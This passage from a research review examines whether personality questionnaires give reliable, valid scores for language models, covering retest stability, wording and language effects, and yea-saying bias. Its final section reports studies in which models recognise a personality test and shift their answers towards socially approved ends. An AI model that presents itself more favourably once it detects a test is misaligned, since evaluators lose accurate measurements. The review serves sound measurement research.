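Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Psychometrics*, report favourable statistics from a different kind of questionnaire. It is based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a 1989 theory that people's willingness to use a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is. The 13 items concern Amazon's product recommendations and whether the respondent intends to keep buying there. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, all now old models, and surveyed 248 people for comparison.

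The researchers created variation without personas. They picked an item at random, gave it a random answer from 1 to 7, and had the model answer the remaining items in random order with all the earlier answers in view. They did this 500 times per model, with only 91 possible starting combinations of item and answer (13 items × 7 answers). As with any questionnaire given in a single conversation, the influence of earlier answers could explain much of the internal consistency that Li and colleagues found.

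Three of the four models passed Li and colleagues' test of convergent validity. LLaMA-2 failed, with an alpha of only 0.41 for purchase intention. All four passed the test of discriminant validity. Perceived usefulness and ease of use explained 44.3% of the variance in GPT-4o's stated purchase intention and 18.4% in GPT-3.5's, compared with 59.9% among the human participants. Li and colleagues call this predictive validity, but they measured the outcome with more questionnaire items rather than actual purchases.

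They also conclude that the models match people, because both usefulness and ease of use had a positive and statistically significant effect on intention in every group. But ease of use had the larger effect among people, with a coefficient of 0.65 against 0.22 for usefulness, while usefulness had the larger effect in all four models (0.46 against 0.30 in GPT-4o, for example). A company that surveyed GPT-4o instead of its customers would probably focus on usefulness when ease of use matters more to them.

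Language alone can produce much of the expected pattern. In *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, Gefen and Larsen (2017) reconstructed much of the Technology Acceptance Model from unrelated newspaper articles, without any respondents. They used latent semantic analysis, which estimates how close words are in meaning from how often they appear in similar contexts. Items about ease of use have similar wording, as do items about usefulness, so the items form the expected groups. Human answers still fitted the theory significantly better than the newspaper data did, but Gefen and Larsen suggest that word patterns may account for a significant portion of the variance in survey research.

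A language model learns such patterns from far more text, probably including papers about the theory itself. Good statistics can show that a model applies them consistently, which LLaMA-2 failed to do, but not that it finds anything useful or intends to buy it. Lin cites this study when arguing that favourable statistics don't settle what, if anything, a score refers to in the model. The same caution applies to the Big Five, which psychologists derived largely from the adjectives people use to describe each other. A more demanding check would use a relationship that holds among people but isn't suggested by the wording of the items. The greater weight people gave to ease of use may be one. None of the four models reproduced it, although the evidence for it here is a single survey of 248 shoppers.

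## Do scores stay the same when the test is repeated or reworded?

People who take the same personality test twice usually get similar scores. A tester can check a language model for this consistency in several ways. Repeating the same prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. Asking the questions in an equivalent form, for instance with the options in reverse order, shows whether the score depends on arbitrary choices of wording and format. Changing the context, such as the language, the earlier conversation or a described setting, shows how widely the score applies. A different score in a different context isn't necessarily an error, since people are also more talkative in a bar than on a bus. But a company that tested a chatbot in English needs to know whether the result holds for customers who use it in Chinese.

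### How unreliable scores limit prediction

Psychologists call the weakening of correlations by random error attenuation. If the errors in a test score X and a criterion Y (the behaviour the score should predict) are unrelated, the expected correlation between them is

$$r_{XY} = \rho\,\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the true scores, and R_X and R_Y are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Neither ρ nor R_Y can exceed 1, so the observed correlation can be at most the square root of R_X, or about 0.63 for a reliability of 0.40. It will usually be lower, because behaviour is also hard to measure. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.70, the expected correlation is 0.26.

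When a tester compares models, reliability also depends on how much the models differ:

$$R_X = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

σ_b is the standard deviation of true scores across models, and σ_e is the standard deviation of one model's score across repeated tests.

### The same prompt again

At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, with only small variations from hardware and request batching. This consistency can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the answers 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.46, 0.06 and 0.48. At temperature zero it always answers 4, so the tester records perfect reliability, but a user whose app samples at a temperature of 1 would get a 2 almost as often as a 4. If a small change in wording swaps the two large probabilities, the answer at temperature zero drops from 4 to 2, although the average answer at temperature 1 moves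 only from 3.02 to 2.98.

In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) gave seven models 21 psychological scales at default settings and asked them to pretend to be human. They repeated the tests five days later, with no model updates in between. They measured agreement between the two sets of answers with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On the five BFI-2 scales, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 for Llama 3 and from −0.23 to 0.49 for GPT-4. A negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

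These figures describe individual answers, and a trait score can be steadier than the answers behind it. GPT-4's kappa for conscientiousness was −0.20, yet its average score was 3.67 on both days because the increases and decreases cancelled out. Comparing only the averages would have missed these changes.

Some newer models gave steadier scores when they played a character. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, took the 44-item BFI twice as each of 100 invented people. When nothing happened between the two tests, trait scores changed by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model. A one-point change in a single answer moves the score on an eight-item scale by 0.125, so most scores can't have changed much. But a model playing a character can answer many of the items from the character description, which it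 doesn't have when it answers as itself.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the Big Five Inventory every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024. Its average openness stayed between 4.01 and 4.23 and its neuroticism between 2.20 and 2.36. Only the highest agreeableness score, 4.37, differed significantly from the model's average for the period, 4.20. OpenAI released a new version of the model during these months, so the figures combine ordinary retest variation with any effect of the update.

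Stability can also depend on what a scale measures. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, with three runs at each of several temperature settings. Scores on general personality questionnaires such as the BFI-2 hardly changed, while scores for depression and anxiety varied most. Fedorinina and colleagues point out that symptoms are less stable than personality traits in people too.

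Part of this difference may come from the statistic they used. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it can become very large when the mean is close to zero, as it often is when a chatbot answers questions about depression. The highest value for DeepSeek-R1 was 223.6%. On a 100-point scale, four scores of 0 and one of 1 would give this figure, and so would four scores of 0 and one of 100. Fedorinina and colleagues advise caution with the largest values.

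### The same question in other words

The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*. They gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the 300-item IPIP questionnaire in three question formats from earlier studies. They then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale, which makes little difference to human scores. The temperature was 0.01, so sampling can't explain the differences in the models' scores. ChatGPT's average scores were as follows.

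| Format | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Lettered options, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Numbered options, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Plain scale, 1 for "agree" | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
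| Plain scale, 1 for "disagree" | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

ChatGPT's openness score fell from 4.48 to 2.57 between two formats that researchers had considered suitable for the same purpose. Gupta and colleagues compared six pairs of formats on each of the five traits and found statistically significant differences in 29 of the 30 comparisons for ChatGPT, and in between 19 and 26 for the Llama 2 models.

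However, the scores may not measure the traits they are labeled with. The five scores in each row are close together, and the format that gave the highest openness also gave the highest neuroticism. In one format, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. Recoding the reverse-keyed items would have lowered that average to about 3.1. Gupta and colleagues don't describe a recoding step, and their scores look like averages of raw answers. If so, the table shows a large change in which options ChatGPT prefers, but little about its openness. Such a change in answering habits would still be a serious problem for a tester. Answering habits can also make scores look consistent when they don't reflect a trait.

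Huang and colleagues varied many more features of the prompt and reached the opposite conclusion. They combined five instructions, including the three that Gupta and colleagues used, with five wordings of the BFI items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders. They tested four models in all 2,500 of the resulting settings, at temperature zero. GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the settings. For most features, the average score under one choice, such as English, was close to the average under the others, and only 7 of the 135 differences were larger than 0.15.

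An average over hundreds of settings can hide large effects in a few. About 3% of the settings gave results far from the rest, and nearly all of these used numbered options in descending order in Arabic or Chinese. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had trouble connecting the numbers with their meanings in these languages. Most researchers use only one setting. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, two random settings will differ by about a third of a point on average, and one pair in twenty will differ by more than 0.8.

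Larger models do not necessarily give more stable scores. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 open models on the BFI and a questionnaire on dark personality traits, with 100 paraphrases of each item. In the 19 smaller models, paraphrasing did not significantly change variability beyond what shuffling the items already caused. It did increase variability in the models with more than 50 billion weights, but there were only four of these. The team also rewrote items to suit a chatbot, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, which suggests that questions about human life are not the main cause of the instability.

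### Language, conversation and setting

Changing the language of a test can raise one model's scores and lower another's. *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an October 2026 article in the Hungarian technology magazine PCWPlus, describes a study published in *Royal Society Open Science*. Researchers at China's University of Science and Technology gave the BFI-2 to five chatbots in English and Chinese, 30 times in each language. ChatGPT-4o's openness averaged 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Chinese.

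Thirty repeats make it unlikely that a gap of 0.71 is due to sampling. The gap is also larger than 0.65, the standard deviation of openness among people in the BFI-2 norms that Bodroža and colleagues used. The two models' scores did not move in the same direction, so the cause is probably not just that the translation is easier or harder to agree with than the original. A tester therefore can't correct for language by adding a constant to every Chinese score, and the ranking of two models may depend on the language of the test.

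Answers also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Tosato and colleagues asked the questionnaire items in 250 random orders, using one conversation per order and a temperature of zero, so the only difference was what the model had already read and answered. Larger models answered more consistently, but even in models with more than 400 billion weights the standard deviation of an answer was above 0.3. An item has a standard deviation of 0.3 if the model answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10%.

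Asking the items in one conversation, instead of each one separately, made the answers of the 19 smaller models more variable and those of the four largest less variable.

Reasoning before answering generally made answers vary more in a comparison that ran every model at a temperature of 0.6. Tosato and colleagues think that a model writes a different justification each time and then chooses the rating that fits it. In several models, the probability of the chosen digit rose even as the answers became less consistent. The added variation makes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 harder to test, because they always reason before replying.

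Scores also change when the prompt describes a situation. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as divorce or job loss. Without a described situation, scores barely changed over five trials. Places raised some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's trait scores by up to 10 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, or about 0.8 points per item. GPT-4o-mini changed less, with conscientiousness typically falling by about 2 points and neuroticism rising by up to 5. When GPT-4o-mini ran inside AutoGen, a software framework for building agents, its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, so the software around a model can evidently affect scores more than the choice of model does.

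Yu and colleagues told the models to consider the situation, so some of the change in scores may come from following that instruction. Huang and colleagues used a less direct method. They had GPT-3.5 write a happy or distressing story before taking the BFI, and its scores stayed close to their usual range.

Wang and colleagues make the clearest comparison with ordinary retest variation. After a life event and a written reflection on it, the characters' trait scores changed by an average of 0.100 to 0.237 points, which was 1.6 to 9.0 times the change without an event, depending on the model. The effect mostly persisted when the researchers reworded the event. After three unrelated exchanges, 63% to 85% of the larger changes were still in the same direction. These changes are a repeatable response to the prompt rather than noise, so something a user mentioned earlier in a chat could affect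 the score.

### Why researchers reach different conclusions

Huang and colleagues suggest that they disagree with Gupta and colleagues because they averaged the answers, while Gupta and colleagues picked the most common of five or ten replies. This explanation is doubtful because Gupta and colleagues mention picking the most common reply only as an alternative to their near-zero temperature, and Huang and colleagues used a temperature of zero themselves. The scoring may be a better explanation, because recoding would cancel much of a format's general tendency to shift answers towards higher options.

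Huang and colleagues report standard deviations of around 0.3 and call this satisfactory reliability. Tosato and colleagues report similar figures and call them persistent instability. Tosato and colleagues' figures are for answers to single items, while Huang and colleagues' are for whole trait scores, which are already averages. Averaging nine items that vary independently would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.1. On that basis, trait scores varied more in Huang and colleagues' study, probably because it changed language, wording and format all at once.

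Huang and colleagues compare GPT-3.5's standard deviations with those of human samples, which are 0.7 to 0.9, and infer that the model does not answer at random. But a respondent who picked every answer from 1 to 5 at random would also fall below the human figures, with a standard deviation of about 0.47 on a nine-item scale. Better evidence against random answers is that GPT-3.5's averages are far from the midpoint of 3. The human figures also describe differences between people, but the relevant comparison is how much one person's score changes when the wording changes.

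How well a test can distinguish models depends on how much their true scores differ compared with the test's error. In Bodroža and colleagues' data, the seven models' average BFI-2 scores had standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.33, depending on the trait, compared with 0.64 to 0.87 for people. Suppose the true standard deviation between models is 0.25 and each score comes from one randomly chosen setting, with an error standard deviation of 0.30. The reliability is then 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.09) = 0.41, and the highest expected correlation with behaviour is 0.64. If people took a test with the same error and their true scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the reliability would be 0.84. This calculation is rough because it combines different models and two versions of the questionnaire, but it shows how a test that is reliable enough for people can be too noisy for comparing chatbots.

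Averaging each model's scores over ten independently chosen settings cuts the error variance in the example to a tenth and raises the reliability to 0.87. Averaging suits a tester who wants a general description of a model. A company that plans to use the model in a single product would do better to test it with that product's system prompt and language, and to vary only the wording of the questions.

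## Do scores reflect a trait or a habit of answering?

A model's scores can stay the same across repeats and rewordings because it tends to choose high numbers regardless of what the statements mean. Psychologists call a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, a response bias. The best-known kind in people is acquiescence, or yea-saying, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

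### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the 50-item IPIP questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The models often agreed with opposite statements, for instance both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

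To measure this, the researchers recoded the reverse-keyed answers as usual, then subtracted the average for the reverse-keyed items from the average for the forward-keyed ones. They call this difference agree bias. A consistent respondent scores near zero because both averages estimate the same trait. A program that answered 5 to everything would score 5 − 1 = 4.

The average agree bias among humans was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of about 1.5, which is very rare among people. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, higher than 89% of the human respondents' but not statistically significant. Sühr and colleagues recorded any failure to answer as a 3, which would have pulled these figures towards zero.

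Results from three 2023 models can't show how common the problem is or how much it distorts comparisons between models. Meyer and colleagues address both questions by separating trait from bias in the answers of 56 models.

### Separating the trait from the habit

Meyer and colleagues start from a simple model of how an answer comes about. If respondent i answers item j, the answer is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

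Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait level, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is random noise. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so a high trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones. The bias moves both in the same direction.

With enough items, the noise averages out. The average raw answers to the forward-keyed items (R_f) and the reverse-keyed items (R_r) are then approximately

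$$R_f = \theta + b, \qquad R_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b and gives the scoring formula introduced earlier, while adding them removes θ and gives an estimate of the bias:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f + R_r) - m$$

Suppose two models rate the items of an extraversion scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint. Model A averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 3.5 on the reverse-keyed ones, while model B averages 3.5 and 2.5.

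| | Average, forward | Average, reverse | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Score from forward items only | Score from recoded reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The two models have the same trait level, but a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would score A one point higher than B, and one with only reverse-keyed items would score A one point lower. The gap between A's two scores is twice its bias. Sühr and colleagues define agree bias as this gap, so GPT-3.5's agree bias of 1.5 corresponds to a bias of 0.75 as the term is used here.

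The equations also show how far bias distorts an ordinary score. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average of the recoded answers is

$$T = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

If GPT-3.5's bias of 0.75 applied equally to every scale of the IPIP questionnaire, it would cancel out for extraversion (p = 0.5) and lower the emotional stability score (p = 0.8) by 0.45 points.

### Comparing variation across many models

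Across a group of respondents, the correlation between R_f and R_r shows whether trait or bias varies more. Models A and B differ only in bias, and A averages higher on both kinds of item. A model C with a trait level of 4.5 and no bias would average 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 1.5 on the reverse-keyed ones. C differs from B only in the trait, and it averages higher than B on the forward-keyed items and lower on the reverse-keyed ones. Differences in bias therefore push the correlation up, and differences in the trait push it down.

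If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages is σ_b² − σ_θ², the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Apart from noise, each average has a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². The correlation ρ and the share of variation due to bias, π_b, are then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

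A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. At zero, respondents differ equally in both.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO-300. The correlations were strongly negative in people and strongly positive in models.

| Trait | 20,993 people | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
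| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Based on these figures, the bias share is 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people. Noise in the averages moves both estimates towards 50%, so the true gap is probably slightly wider.

The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number to all 300 items. Four were small, but TildeOpen-30b has 30 billion weights. Without the five, the bias share is still about 78–87%.

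Among the 46 open-weight models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between size and absolute bias was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism.

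Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human respondent, and even the proprietary models are clearly more biased than that average. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes noise from the human answers. But averaging also cancels out people's opposite tendencies to agree or disagree, so it makes individuals look less biased than they are. The comparison with the median person is fairer, and the proprietary models do better in it.

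### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

A response bias can make the items of a scale agree with each other even if they don't measure a trait. Two items keyed the same way share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is σ_θ² + σ_b². For two items keyed in opposite directions, recoding flips the bias in one of them, and the covariance becomes σ_θ² − σ_b². Averaged over all pairs in a long scale, this comes to approximately

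$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

Suppose the variance across models is 0.15 for the trait and 0.85 for the bias, and noise adds a variance of 0.60 to each answer. If every item is forward-keyed, the average correlation between items is 1 / 1.60 = 0.63, which looks like good evidence of a trait. The correlation falls to 0.23 if a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, and to 0.09 if half are. If the trait and bias variances were swapped, reverse-keying half the items would lower the correlation only from 0.63 to 0.53.

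Meyer and colleagues found much the same pattern in real tests. They added 24 tests of risk preference, which 1,507 people had taken in a laboratory, to the five IPIP-NEO scales. The added tests included questionnaires on impulsiveness and thrill-seeking, as well as choices between gambles. Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions, though "keying balance" is a plainer name.

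On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests that correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 tests, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the apparent consistency of the models' answers, so it predicts almost all of the variation in consistency. Differences in the tests' subject and format might explain part of this, but the correlation was only −0.41 for people who took the same tests.

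This result also helps in judging the favourable evidence from Serapio-García and colleagues, who had models play invented people. They used the same questionnaire, so a habit of agreeing could not have produced Flan-PaLM 540B's high alphas, and the model must have been responding to the content of the statements. On a balanced scale, noise or bias should produce very low alphas, like those of the base models. Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-examine published reliability figures, and figures from questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items need it most.

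The evidence did not support several alternative explanations. Meyer and colleagues repeated the tests on the open-weight models with and without earlier items in the conversation, with two ways of extracting the answer, and with the options in normal and reversed order. In all ten conditions, the correlation between keying and consistency was between −0.83 and −0.95. Models sometimes mishandle negations, which reverse-keyed items often contain, but leaving out the items with negations changed the forward–reverse correlations on the Big Five by no more than 0.08.

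### Gambles and changing profiles

Behavioural tasks have the same problem. Meyer and colleagues found that consistency fell sharply on tasks in which the risky gamble was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, just as it did on balanced questionnaires. Average bias was also larger on the risk tests (0.51) than on the personality tests (0.30). They suggest the difference may be because models saw more personality questionnaires than risk tests in training.

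In one of these tasks, the gambles with stated odds, the risky option changes position when the gamble switches between gains and losses. Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. A model that did the same would always pick the same letter, and the method would count this real preference as a response bias. This weakness affects only one task, so it can't explain the overall pattern.

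Bias also makes a model's profile depend on which items the tester uses. Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice, once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed ones, on every test that had enough of both. Average absolute bias on these tests was 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.23 for the proprietary ones. The forward-keyed and reverse-keyed profiles differed substantially even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. A tester could therefore make a model look extraverted or cautious by choosing the right items.

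### It isn't only yea-saying

Sühr and colleagues suggest that, during training, human raters preferred models that agreed with them, and that this taught the models to agree with questionnaire items too. If so, nearly all models should lean towards agreement, but in the larger sample Meyer and colleagues found that some leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. The direction and size of a model's bias were fairly stable across similar tests, but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Meyer and colleagues do not settle what causes the bias.

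They also argue that favourable self-presentation can't be the explanation, because a model biased towards appearing calm and kind would agree with flattering items and reject unflattering ones, and the method counts that pattern as a trait.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for yea-saying outside personality tests. Five models answered questions about legal texts, worded in several ways, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that the models leaned towards answering "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

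The published counts fit a bias whose direction depends on the model and the language, rather than a general lean towards "no". A consistent model answers "yes" to one of these two questions and "no" to the other, so half its answers should be "yes". In English, the share of "yes" answers was 49% for GPT-4o and 60% to 65% for the other four models. In German, it ranged from 43% for Mistral Small to 67% for Llama 3.3 70B. Instead of using the 50% baseline, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. That comparison is misleading for the "disagree" question, where "no" corresponds to the first option. Because the bias varies, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount of agreement from every score.

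### What a high bias share can mean

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. Suppose bias varies equally among people and among models, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.70, bias accounts for 11% of the variance in their scores. If models' trait levels have a standard deviation of only 0.10, bias accounts for 86%.

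Models probably differ little on these traits. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the proprietary models' bias was no larger than the median person's on two traits, so a lack of trait differences may matter more for these models than unusual bias. Balanced keying would remove the bias from a comparison of such models, but the remaining differences might be very small.

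The bias share also doesn't reflect a trait level that all models have in common. If all 56 models had an agreeableness of exactly 4 and differed only in bias, the bias share would be 100%, even though each model's trait estimate would correctly be 4. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about how models rank against each other than about whether chatbots in general are agreeable. The trait estimates in this sample clustered near the midpoint, but a model that gives the same answer to every item gets an estimate of exactly 3, whatever it is like in conversation, so the weakest models contribute to that clustering.

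The sample is also a limitation, because the main results mostly describe small open-weight models. Their median size was about 7.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The ten proprietary models were not independent cases, since they included three from Anthropic's Claude family and three versions of GPT-5.4. With ten models, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to 0.78. Meyer and colleagues accept that this group is too small for separate conclusions and treat its results as descriptive. They add that it covers most of the proprietary models available at the time (April and May 2026), that its forward–reverse correlations were positive but weaker, and that the pattern was about equally strong in smaller and larger open-weight models. That comparison included no models above 70 billion weights. It is unclear how much the conclusion applies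 to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

Each model also counted as one respondent, tested in its default state at temperature zero. Meyer and colleagues reply that the default state matters most to users, and that temperature zero removes sampling noise and makes the results repeatable. Given the size of the effects, they think it implausible that higher temperatures would change the results much.

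Temperature zero can still exaggerate bias. The previous section gave the example of a model that answers 4 only slightly more often than 2. If it did so on every item, its estimated bias would be 1 at temperature zero and almost nothing at a temperature of 1. Few models can be so evenly balanced on every item, so temperature zero could hardly turn the human pattern into the one found in models, but it could inflate the estimates for individual models. A tester can check for this by repeating the items at an ordinary temperature, if the service allows that setting.

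Finally, the equation treats bias as a constant that a respondent adds to every answer on a test. Meyer and colleagues say they kept the equation simple deliberately. It has no term for a preference for extreme answers or for the midpoint, and adding such terms would require tests designed to tell them apart. A model that failed to recognise "I keep my cool" as the opposite of worrying would also appear biased, even if it had no preference for high or low numbers. Both faults are equally bad for someone comparing scores, but the difference matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, because better comprehension might fix one and not the other.

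### Balancing the test or modelling the bias

As their main remedy, Meyer and colleagues propose using fully balanced tests or estimating trait and bias separately with a model like theirs. Any tester who has kept the raw answers can make these separate estimates with the two formulas above. The formulas can also help show whether an update changed a model's trait estimate or only its habit of answering. They require several forward-keyed and several reverse-keyed items, but not equal numbers of each.

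Good reverse-keyed items are hard to write, so Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items. A 5 would mean "Very Accurate" for some statements and "Very Inaccurate" for others. Nobody has tested this yet. Reversing the scale on every item did not help, because the bias still affected all items alike. Reversing it on half should cancel a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but probably not a preference for agreeing, because "Very Accurate" expresses agreement wherever it appears on the scale.

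Other researchers have written new test items for language models. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, argue that the failure of human questionnaires doesn't show that models lack stable patterns of response. Their 48-item test has one scale for distress, flaws and loss of control, and another for warmth, absorption and meaning. Alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across the versions they tried.

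However, only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed (p = 1/6), so two thirds of a model's bias remains in its score and can still raise alpha considerably. In the test's favour, different versions of the same scale correlated at 0.84 on average, while the two scales correlated with each other at only 0.27. A general habit of agreeing would have raised scores on both scales together, so the scales probably don't mainly measure that habit.

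Balanced keying helps separate a trait from a habit of agreeing only if the reverse-keyed items are scored in reverse. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote items about chatbot habits such as adding disclaimers, reverse-keyed about half of the rating items, and gave each item 30 times at a temperature of 1. The items formed five groups, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras set each item's scoring direction by its correlation with the rest of its group. If a habit of agreeing makes ratings of a statement and its opposite rise together, this procedure scores both in the same direction, which raises alpha. The high alphas are therefore weaker evidence of a trait than they would be if each item's meaning had fixed its direction in advance.

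A more radical alternative does without questionnaires. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. They repeated every rating five times at a temperature of 1 and split the rating y_ijk, which model j gave to word i on repeat k, into parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

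Here μ is the overall average, τ_i is how far above or below μ the models together rate the word, β_j is the model's general lean towards high or low ratings, ι_ij is its reaction to that particular word, and ε_ijk is noise. Bias is confined to β_j, so it can't be mistaken for a reaction to a particular word. Those reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. They also formed a pattern specific to each model. A model's departures from the others on 13 scales predicted its departures on the remaining scale better than the other models' departures did.

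This is the best evidence so far that models differ in more than their answering habits. But the test doesn't produce familiar trait scores, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict anything a model does outside the rating task. A company can't yet use these differences to decide which chatbot will be more patient with its customers.

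## Do models recognise the tests and present themselves favourably?

Balanced keying cancels out a bias toward high numbers, but not social desirability bias, which is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. The questionnaire may also have been in the model's training data, and the model may draw on that when it answers.

The equations from the previous section show why keying doesn't help. Let d be the distance a respondent moves its answers towards the approved end of a trait, and take conscientiousness, where people approve of high scores. The average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items become

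$$R_f = \theta + d + b, \qquad R_r = 2m - \theta - d + b$$

and the trait estimate comes out as θ + d. Suppose the true level is 3.5 on a five-point scale, d is 0.8 and the response bias b is 0.5. The two averages are then 4.8 and 2.2. The formulas recover the bias of 0.5 correctly, but they put the trait at 4.3. Lin adds that if a model agrees with nearly every desirable item, the items correlate more strongly, which raises alpha and can merge separate traits into one general factor.

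### More questions, more flattering answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this bias in language models. The researchers sent a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, starting a new conversation for each batch. A personality test is hard to recognise from one item but obvious from 20.

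The researchers also checked whether models could identify the source of the questions from five random items. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4's scores moved in the approved direction on all five traits.

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items together | Change in human standard deviations |
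|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
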